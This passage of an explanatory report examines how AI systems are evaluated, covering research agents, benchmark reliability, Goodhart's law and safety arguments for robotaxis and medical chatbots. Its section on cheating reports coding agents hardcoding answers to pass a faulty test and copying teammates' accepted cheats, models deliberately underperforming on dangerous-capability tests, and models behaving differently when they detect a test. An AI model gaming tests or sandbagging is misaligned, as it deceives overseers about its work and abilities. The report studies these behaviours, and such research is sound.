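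In an earlier report under the same title, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. The agents still fell short, or needed help, on more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which a reader might not guess from the announcement.

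Much of research is also not well defined. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional money for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in unusual depth, and the agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them.

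The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent.

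The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents needed to redesign the study, but they responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A fairly accurate grader was not enough, because the agents had good evidence that the work was poor but didn't know what to do about it.

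Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same problems, so the result doesn't seem peculiar to one system. Newer versions of both models have since been released. Blind review would remove the bias, but it is also unreliable. The NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers and found that a second round of review would reject about half of the papers accepted in the first.

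### Ceilings and floors

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. Its ceiling is what it achieves in at least one of several attempts, and its floor is what it achieves in all of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

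From the six answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would include at least one correct answer (the ceiling) or would all be correct (the floor). If c of the six are correct, the second chance is the number of ways to choose four correct answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

| Correct answers out of six | Accuracy on a single try | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
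| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they passed 86% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

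If these five models' errors had been spread randomly across questions, a model with 97% accuracy would have answered correctly 16 times in a row only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. A company may therefore be able to find the tasks its system gets wrong and give them to people, but repeating a question the system got wrong will often produce another wrong answer.

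Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 96% to 98% for the best models, and they weren't asked to answer 16 times. Volunteers had the most trouble with logic and arithmetic, while misreading images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Someone who trusts a model because it is reliable at arithmetic may therefore trust it too much to interpret photographs.

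Reliability matters most when nobody checks each result. A programmer can throw away a bad suggestion and ask again, so a system whose best answers are very good may be enough for her. A company that uses a system with 97% accuracy to process 10,000 invoices a night without supervision would have 300 mistakes to deal with.

### Where the gap is closing

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled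 people METR has tested on coding and optimisation.

The same progress makes models harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's old tasks were long, and the model could already do most of the set. New tasks take a lot of work to create, because people have to do them first to show how long they take. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, and a model released a few months later might solve most of them.

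A time horizon of 27 hours means success about half the time on tasks of that length, but OpenAI found that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. METR's is for the best models on tasks with clear instructions, and an OpenAI researcher may step in simply because she has changed her mind. But these differences are much of what separates a test from a job, where instructions are often vague and the goal can change halfway through.

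The evidence so far suggests that the gap between automatically graded tasks and useful work is closing where people can specify what good work requires. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Models' worst results are improving as well as their best. Claude Fable 5.1 met the strictest standard in Humanity's First Exam for 50% of families, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 74%. Developers can even train a model to satisfy a maintainer's unwritten preferences once a benchmark like FrontierCode has made them explicit.

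The gap persists where the work is mostly deciding what to do. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models lag on this work but may catch up. One likely cause of the lag is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the same might not be true elsewhere.

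## What happens when people and systems are rewarded for the score

Developers reward a model for correct answers during training, and customers and investors reward developers for high scores. Either reward can raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy. Central banks had set targets for particular measures of the money supply that had moved fairly predictably with the rest of the economy. These relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In his account, reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), he says he meant this as a joke.

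Donald Campbell, the psychologist who had worked with Fiske on convergent validity, reached a similar view independently. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), he added that the pressure damages the activity being measured. For example, when some American police departments came under pressure to solve a larger share of reported crimes, officers could improve the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed, and any false confessions closed cases without catching the culprits. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test results taught the answers to questions from the final test.

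The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was writing about the growing number of official audits of British universities. She later argued in *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000) that everyone knows such audits really test how easy academics are to audit, though they appear to test how well academics work. Her version is stronger than Goodhart's because it doesn't allow for a measure that loses only some of its value when it becomes a target.

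### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four ways that pursuing a metric can make it diverge from the goal. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from the error in any imperfect metric. A buyer who picks the model with the highest score tends to pick one whose score was partly luck, so the model will probably do worse in use than its score suggests.

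Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a metric so far that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose people usually spend longer watching videos they enjoy. A recommendation system that maximises viewing time may still show them videos they watch compulsively and later regret, because the data that made viewing time look like a good guide to enjoyment included few such videos.

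In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric by changing something that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers from a chatbot may tend to be better because they contain more information. If the automated grader used in training learns to favour length, the chatbot will write longer answers that are no better.

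Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with different goals to exploit the metric, as the contractors in Texarkana did. A coding agent can do the same by writing a program that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described models as too weak for such strategies, but that is no longer true.

These mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies. A longer test reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from padding its answers or an agent from cheating.

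### How much a very high score is worth

The effect of luck is easy to calculate. Let M be a system's score and G its true value, both in standard deviations from the average. If they correlate at r and the relationship is a straight line, the expected true value of a system with score M is:

E(G | M) = rM

If r is 0.7, a system that scores 3 standard deviations above average has an expected true value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Under a bell curve, its true value would usually be between about 0.7 and 3.5. The buyer should expect some disappointment, but the system is almost certainly better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because people can discount high scores in advance. If all the scores are equally reliable, the discount doesn't change the ranking.

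*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors in the score are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, a higher score among the top scorers can indicate lower true value. Suppose most models score between 60% and 90% on a test, but one weak model has memorised the questions and scores 100%. A buyer who chooses the top scorer will get the weak model, and would have done better with one that scored 85%.

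### What happens to the parts nobody measures

Rewards, like value capture, can also change what people work on. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between accuracy, which a benchmark measures, and clear explanations, which it doesn't. If a is the effort spent on accuracy and b the effort spent on explanations, let the true value of the product be:

V = √a + √b

The square roots represent diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of effort on the same part adds less than the one before.

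| Effort on accuracy | Effort on explanations | Value of accuracy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A developer who moves all the effort to accuracy raises the measured part by 41% and lowers the true value by 29%. Most of that loss comes late in the shift. Moving the first 25 units lowers the true value by less than half a point, while moving the last unit alone lowers it by almost a whole point. A modest reward for accuracy may therefore do little harm. A reward can also make people work harder. If it doubled the developer's total effort, putting all 200 units into accuracy would give a true value of √200, or 14.1, the same as the original even split.

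Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about what a goal leaves out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine pursues that goal as far as it can. If its actions settle into a stable state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its minimum.

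This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem covers cases where it isn't. For any level of value u, however low, the machine will eventually reduce the total value to u or less if an attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that, for every u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable. In the example of the developer, effort can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 10. The loss could be much larger if neglect made something worse, as when a product destroys public trust.

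Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. In their simulation, when the system optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, the total value rises, levels off and then falls. The total eventually drops below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the designers include.

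The theorem doesn't apply if the machine can pursue its goal while holding everything else constant, since any gain in the measured attributes is then a real gain. It also doesn't apply if people stop the machine early or keep changing its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement if each new goal covers the attributes that currently matter most, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. AI companies are somewhere between these cases. They revise their benchmarks and listen to customers, but neither process necessarily keeps pace with the training of new models.

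### What developers do for a score

Chatbot Arena is a popular website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let some companies test several versions of a model privately and decide which ratings to publish. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

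Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck affected the ratings. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap isn't surprising. But if a company tested 27 equally good versions with the same margin of error and published only the best rating, that rating would be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. This is regressional Goodhart, which can happen without cheating.

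Companies also receive many of the questions that people ask their models on Chatbot Arena. To find out how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data coming from the site. They tested the versions on 500 other questions from the site, using GPT-4o to choose between their answers and those of a Llama model. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

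The training clearly didn't make the model better at everything, but it may have made it more useful to people who ask the kinds of questions common on the site. A multiple-choice exam is a poor way to test that. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after suspecting that the site treated its models unfairly. That is a reason to read their criticism of rivals carefully, but it doesn't affect the result with the identical copies.

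Training on the test questions is a more serious problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the weaknesses of benchmarks, published between 2014 and 2024. In one, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to Codeforces, a programming contest site, before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. In another, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

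Outsiders often can't check benchmark results. One study in the review examined 24 leading benchmarks for language models and found that only four provided the scripts needed to reproduce the results. Some developers may even have a reason to want a low score, for example if a model that seems able to help make weapons would face stricter regulation. Researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing as well as before on tests of harmless ones.

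Eriksson and colleagues started from well-known critical papers, followed their citations and kept only work mainly about problems with benchmarks. Their review is therefore good evidence that these problems occur in many fields, but not of how common they are among benchmarks in general.

### Systems that cheat, and copy cheating

A system can earn a high score in a way nobody intended. Eriksson and colleagues describe software that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, because most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed one. Such software would be least useful for undiagnosed patients. Unlike this software, today's coding agents sometimes break rules.

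In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026) studied how this behaviour spreads (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write special code for particular test inputs and told them to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could fail the test honestly, report the task, or cheat to pass the test.

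In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' latest programs, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a sentence explaining that programs are accepted if they pass the visible tests | 33% |
| A record with only honest programs | 4% |
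| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them don't mean much. But a separate comparison confirmed the effect of explaining how programs are accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read the sentence explaining this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record and didn't read the sentence. The agents' only reward for passing was acceptance.

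Other agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat, which may be why rejection offered only partial protection. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, although the system labelled nothing as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

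Each task contained a test that only a cheat could pass, so the percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

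The experiments are still strong evidence that testing a single agent can badly underestimate how often the same model will cheat in a team. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Why a new test may not be enough

When a benchmark stops being useful, developers usually replace it with a harder one or keep the new questions secret. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, agree that this is necessary but think it treats each failure as a flaw in one test. The same companies then compete on the new test, under the same pressure, until it stops being useful too. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them, which a stricter emissions limit would not have caught.

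Gasser and colleagues want regulators and other evaluators to check regularly whether a metric still measures what it was meant to measure. A benchmark would expire unless someone revalidated it, and evaluators with different incentives would check one another. Evaluators would also study how old tests failed. For example, if scores rise but results in real use don't improve, that is evidence about what developers have been optimising and a reason to write new questions. Monitoring a system after its release helps, but developers can learn to satisfy the monitoring too.

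Gasser and colleagues argue convincingly that metrics are repeatedly replaced. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro only months after recommending it in place of SWE-bench Verified, although the main reason was faulty problems, not gaming. But their claim that all metrics inevitably decay under enough pressure goes too far. Salaudeen and Hardt's results suggest that ImageNet still ranked designs reliably after most of a decade of competition.

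They also exaggerate when they say that AI models adapt during testing without human involvement. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, and its developer decides whether to train it on the results. Vaid's agents did change their behaviour without retraining, but only because they could read one another's work. Evaluators can prevent that kind of sharing on many tests.

### Measures that are hard to improve dishonestly

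Defenders of metrics can reply that Goodhart's law is mainly a problem for proxies. A developer can raise a model's exam score by training it on the questions, but a robotaxi company can't train its cars to cause fewer deaths without making them safer. On this view, people should reward results that matter in themselves.

A measure is not safe to reward just because it counts deaths. During the Vietnam War, the American military replaced its inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a count of bodies, which was easier to verify, and then judged units by that count. Campbell argues that commanders began to pursue bodies for their own sake, and that this contributed to the massacre of civilians at My Lai. The body count was a proxy for winning the war, whereas fewer road injuries are part of what people want from a self-driving car.

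People can also hide the harm. The police could leave crimes out of their figures because nobody else kept a record of the complaints. Injury crashes are harder to hide, since the people involved, the police and insurers may all have records of them. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the company would have had to conceal about 840 injury crashes to report 183 instead of the expected 1,024. That is hard to believe, but a company could more easily influence doubtful cases, such as whether a sore neck counts as an injury.

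A rate is easier to manipulate than a count, as miles per disengagement showed. Suppose Waymo added 100 million miles on quiet roads where its cars had 0.2 injury crashes per million miles. Its overall rate would fall from 0.67 to about 0.55, even though the cars were no safer and had been in 20 more injury crashes. Comparing the cars with human drivers on the same roads would remove most of this apparent improvement, because human drivers presumably also crash less there.

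Choosing easy cases is a greater danger in medicine. Campbell describes employment offices that rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. A company whose medical chatbot is judged by its users' recovery could similarly turn away people with complicated illnesses. Researchers can prevent this in a trial by assigning patients at random, but a company can choose its own customers.

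Injury rates therefore remain much more reliable than exam scores when companies are rewarded for them, as long as outsiders can check the crashes and the human drivers used for comparison drive on similar roads. But a company rewarded only for avoiding injuries could neglect other things that matter. It could program its cars to stop whenever they were uncertain, which might prevent some crashes but would also block traffic and delay ambulances.

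## How to choose a measure and justify it

If a city rewards a robotaxi company for avoiding injuries and then finds its ambulances stuck behind stationary cars, it probably chose a number that was available and clearly important before working out what decision the number was for. Starting from the decision takes longer, but it often changes what people measure.

### Starting from the decision

Doctors learn not to order a test if the result won't change how they treat the patient. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) applies the same rule to exams for health workers, using the PSA blood test as an example. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but experts no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the result is often high in men without cancer, it leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't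 help. The same test is still useful for a different decision, how to manage men who have already had treatment.

Before choosing a measure for an AI system, an evaluator can write down who will make the decision, whom it will affect, which outcomes matter, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a health service is deciding whether a chatbot may advise patients about new symptoms. Managers will decide, but the decision will affect patients and hospital staff. The outcomes that matter include how soon seriously ill people get help, how many healthy people go to hospital unnecessarily, and whether people who write poorly get worse advice. An exam score is not one of these outcomes, though it may be evidence about them.

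The service can make two mistakes. It can approve a chatbot that does more harm than good, at a cost of F, or reject one that does more good than harm, at a cost of R. If p is the probability that the chatbot does more good than harm, the expected cost of approving it is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of rejecting it is pR. Approval is the better choice when

p > F / (F + R)

If wrongly approving the chatbot would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the service should be at least 90% sure before it approves. In a small pilot where nurses check every answer, the two mistakes might be about equally bad, and then anything over 50% is enough. Nobody can calculate F and R exactly, but writing them down can show that two people who seem to disagree about the evidence actually disagree about which mistake is worse. The formula leaves out a third option, waiting for more evidence.

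### Kane's validity argument

Messick held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted. Michael Kane, of the American exam developer Educational Testing Service, turned this idea into a procedure. The evaluator writes out the chain of claims leading from the score to the decision, then looks for evidence for and against each claim.

The chain from test score to decision has four steps. Scoring is the claim that the score accurately records what the system did. Generalisation is the claim that the system would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind. Extrapolation is the claim that test performance indicates real-life performance, and the decision step is the claim that real-life performance justifies a given action. Cook and Hatala advise evaluators to list the assumptions behind each step before collecting evidence, and to test the most doubtful ones first.

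Here are two such arguments, one based on a robotaxi company's injury crashes and the other on a language model's score on medical exam questions.

| Step | This robotaxi service may expand by doubling its fleet in a city where it already operates | This model may advise patients about new symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | The company counts all its injury crashes. Outsiders can check this against police and insurance records. | The examiners mark the answers correctly. This is easy to check for multiple-choice questions. |
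| Generalisation | The crash rate isn't just luck. This is convincing for injuries after many millions of miles, but less so for deaths. | The model would do as well on other exam questions. This is plausible if the questions are new to it. |
| Extrapolation | The extra cars will be as safe as the existing ones. This is likely on the same streets with the same software. | Patients will benefit from what the model knows. **Weakest step:** people using a model can do much worse than the model alone. |
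| Decision | Fewer injuries are a good enough reason to allow more cars. **Weakest step:** the crash rate leaves out traffic, blocked ambulances and jobs. | Better advice will improve patients' health, including that of people who write poorly. This needs a trial. |

Waymo could make a good case for the first three steps of the robotaxi argument. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on British safety rules, cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo supplied data for the study, but it is still a useful check on the crash counts because an insurance claim doesn't depend on whether the police attended the crash.

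The decision step is harder. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which adapts Kane's method to AI benchmarks, suggests that a rule for acting on a score should reflect what people value, treat different groups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. For example, a power cut that strands 500 robotaxis in a city could strand 1,000 after the fleet doubles, although the crash rate per mile would not change.

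If the company wanted to expand to a snowy city instead, extrapolating from its crash record would become the weakest step. In the insurance institute's comparison, Waymo's advantage over human drivers already differed greatly between Phoenix and San Francisco. How well the same crash record supports an expansion can therefore depend on the city.

The weak step in the medical argument is the one that failed in Bean and colleagues' experiment with members of the public. Adding 10,000 exam questions would strengthen the generalisation step but not this one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* borrows Kane's comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge, where the bridge is useless if one span collapses. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure of three steps and 50% sure of the fourth. If the doubts are independent, the argument has a 49% chance of holding. Removing all doubt about the three strong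 steps would raise this to only 50%, while becoming 80% sure of the weak one would raise it to 78%.

An evaluator who can't strengthen a weak step can narrow the claim instead. The health service might let the model advise only nurses, who know which symptoms to ask about. But the narrower claim needs its own evidence, since the health workers in the Nigerian study were poor at spotting the model's bad advice.

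### One number, several numbers or a minimum

Evaluators who care about several outcomes can combine their measures into a single index, publish them separately, or set a minimum for each. Suppose the health service scores two chatbots out of 100 on three measures.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on urgency is correct | 90 | 70 |
| Patients understand the advice | 60 | 90 |
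| Patients finish the conversation | 70 | 80 |
| Index with equal weights | 73 | 80 |
| Index with 60% of the weight on urgency and 20% on each of the others | 80 | 76 |

Chatbot B wins with equal weights, and chatbot A wins when urgency counts for more. If urgency has a weight of w and the other two measures share the rest equally, the chatbots tie when

90w + 65(1 − w) = 70w + 85(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.5. Anyone who gives urgency more than half the weight should prefer A. An index is convenient for people who agree on the weights, but everyone else needs the separate scores to work out their own ranking. Publishing separate scores has a drawback too, because a company with 20 of them can advertise the few on which it leads.

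If the service instead requires at least 80 for urgency and 50 for each of the other measures, A passes and B fails, whatever the weights. A minimum for urgency makes sense if clear writing can't compensate for telling someone with a stroke to go to bed. Minimums also limit the damage from rewarding a score. In the earlier example of a developer dividing effort between accuracy and explanations, requiring at least a quarter of the effort to go to explanations would have prevented most of the loss.

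But a minimum doesn't rank the systems that pass, and it exaggerates the difference between scores of 79 and 80. Luck can also decide whether a system near the minimum passes. If the urgency score comes from 200 cases, a chatbot whose long-run accuracy is exactly 80% has about an even chance of scoring at least 80% on the test. The service would have to require about 170 correct answers, or 85%, to keep that chatbot's chance of passing to 5% or less. It would then reject nearly half of the chatbots whose long-run accuracy is 85%, so the right pass mark again depends on which mistake is worse.

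For most public decisions, the best arrangement is probably to set a minimum score for each serious harm and publish the other scores separately. Buyers can then apply their own weights to those scores when comparing the systems that pass.

### Finding the missing evidence

Asking the people who will use a system what could go wrong is often the easiest way to improve its evaluation. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to do this before choosing any metrics. Evaluators read internal documents and interview managers, users and people the system will affect. They turn the concerns they hear into defined constructs, then list what they could observe about each one and whether they can test it on a computer or only in the workplace.

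Their example is an imaginary rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for controller jobs. Recruiters are short of time, so they may accept the top-ranked candidates without question, and a chatbot's summary may shape their opinion before they read the application. An accuracy test of the software would miss both problems, so the evaluators plan to find out how often recruiters overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary or the application first.

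This method mostly requires staff time. It helps an organisation decide what to measure, but it doesn't show whether the system works. Holmes and colleagues had not yet tried it in a real organisation. They warn that many organisations lack the necessary skills, that internal documents are often out of date, and that office politics can limit what people reveal. For example, a recruiter who finds the software useless may not want to say so to the manager who bought it.

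Randomised trials can show whether a system changes what happens to people, as in the Kenyan clinics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, several of which address problems that are unusual in drug trials. For example, members of the control group may use a chatbot on their own phones, and the developer may update the model during the trial. Researchers should therefore monitor who uses AI and keep the model version fixed. A result such as "AI makes doctors better" is too vague, so they should also be able to state the effect of a specific kind of AI access on a specific outcome, and give the people studied, the period, the comparison and the margin of error.

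For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This means that if AI had no effect, a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 0.5% of the time. Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect under the stricter limit requires about 70% more participants. The trial described earlier, comparing an older and a newer medical model, would need about 18,300 patients in each group instead of 10,800.

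That is reasonable for findings that other researchers will build on, because when social science studies are repeated, the effects are typically less than half as large. It is less reasonable for a clinic deciding whether to keep a cheap and probably harmless tool. No one has tested the guidelines as a set either, and their writers acknowledge that AI changes faster than researchers can usually complete a trial.

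Monitoring after release covers the current system and its real users, and can detect harms too rare to appear in a trial. California's new reports on robotaxis that stop in traffic are an example of such monitoring. If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations with no reported serious harm, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, provided someone would have noticed and reported any that occurred. Monitoring costs relatively little once the reporting system exists. However, it detects many harms only after they have happened, and without a control group it is often hard to tell whether the system caused them.

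To try to find problems earlier, engineers write a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It resembles a validity argument, but is about a machine instead of a score. UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' safety standard for self-driving vehicles, adds safety performance indicators, which are measures tied to specific claims in the safety case. Some count crashes and near misses. Others track how often parts fail, how often the car meets objects it can't identify, or how often its emergency responses work.

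Suppose a car has two computers, either of which can drive it, and each takes a minute to restart after a crash. The safety case assumes that each crashes once a year. If the crashes are independent and the computers run all the time, both will be down together about once in 263,000 years. If each computer actually crashes once a day, both will be down together about once every two years, or more than once a day in a fleet of 1,000 cars. Passengers might not notice when one computer crashes, because the other can still drive the car, but an indicator that counts single crashes would show within days that the assumption is wrong.

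Safety cases need skilled engineers, detailed records from every car and someone independent to check the reasoning. They can reveal a false assumption before anyone gets hurt, but they can't determine how much risk people should accept.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Britain is trying to settle that question by law. The Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall.

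The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise disagreed. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that a minister publish the standard. When the government later proposed the "competent and careful" driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

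In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for self-driving cars, such as obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards early and interacting safely with emergency services. One principle is that the cars should avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. This could work as a minimum requirement, where an overall improvement in safety wouldn't make up for failing to meet it, but the draft doesn't define "disproportionate".

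The department also commissioned Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues to hold six workshops asking members of the public about the phrase "careful and competent". Participants often found it ambiguous but accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. They mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics, as the department's principles do.

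The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small for reliable statistics for some time, police records miss some collisions, and crash figures don't exist when a minister first has to approve a car. These are good reasons not to require a crash rate from a new company, but weaker reasons not to require one before a large expansion. Even if careful drivers had injury crashes at half the rate of Waymo's human baseline, Waymo's reported rate would be 64% lower than theirs.

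Without a target, the British plan depends on the department's assumption that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible, but a car could pass a driving test and still have a fault that no careful person has, such as stopping in the road because the traffic lights are off. The act requires an annual report on how the cars perform, which could test the assumption, but only if the government says in advance what result would show that it is wrong.

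The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The transport industry body ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs have since debated the cars' safety. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the IMI wants the rules to cover technicians who work on the cars. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, says the full framework will be completed in late 2027.

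Permitting driverless cars also involves decisions beyond safety. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examines who should be able to permit driverless passenger services in the city. Its criteria include congestion and accessibility as well as road danger, and it discusses job losses among drivers. Londoners have a better claim than a national minister to decide whether their streets have room for thousands more cars, even if the minister is well placed to decide whether a car drives carefully enough for Britain.

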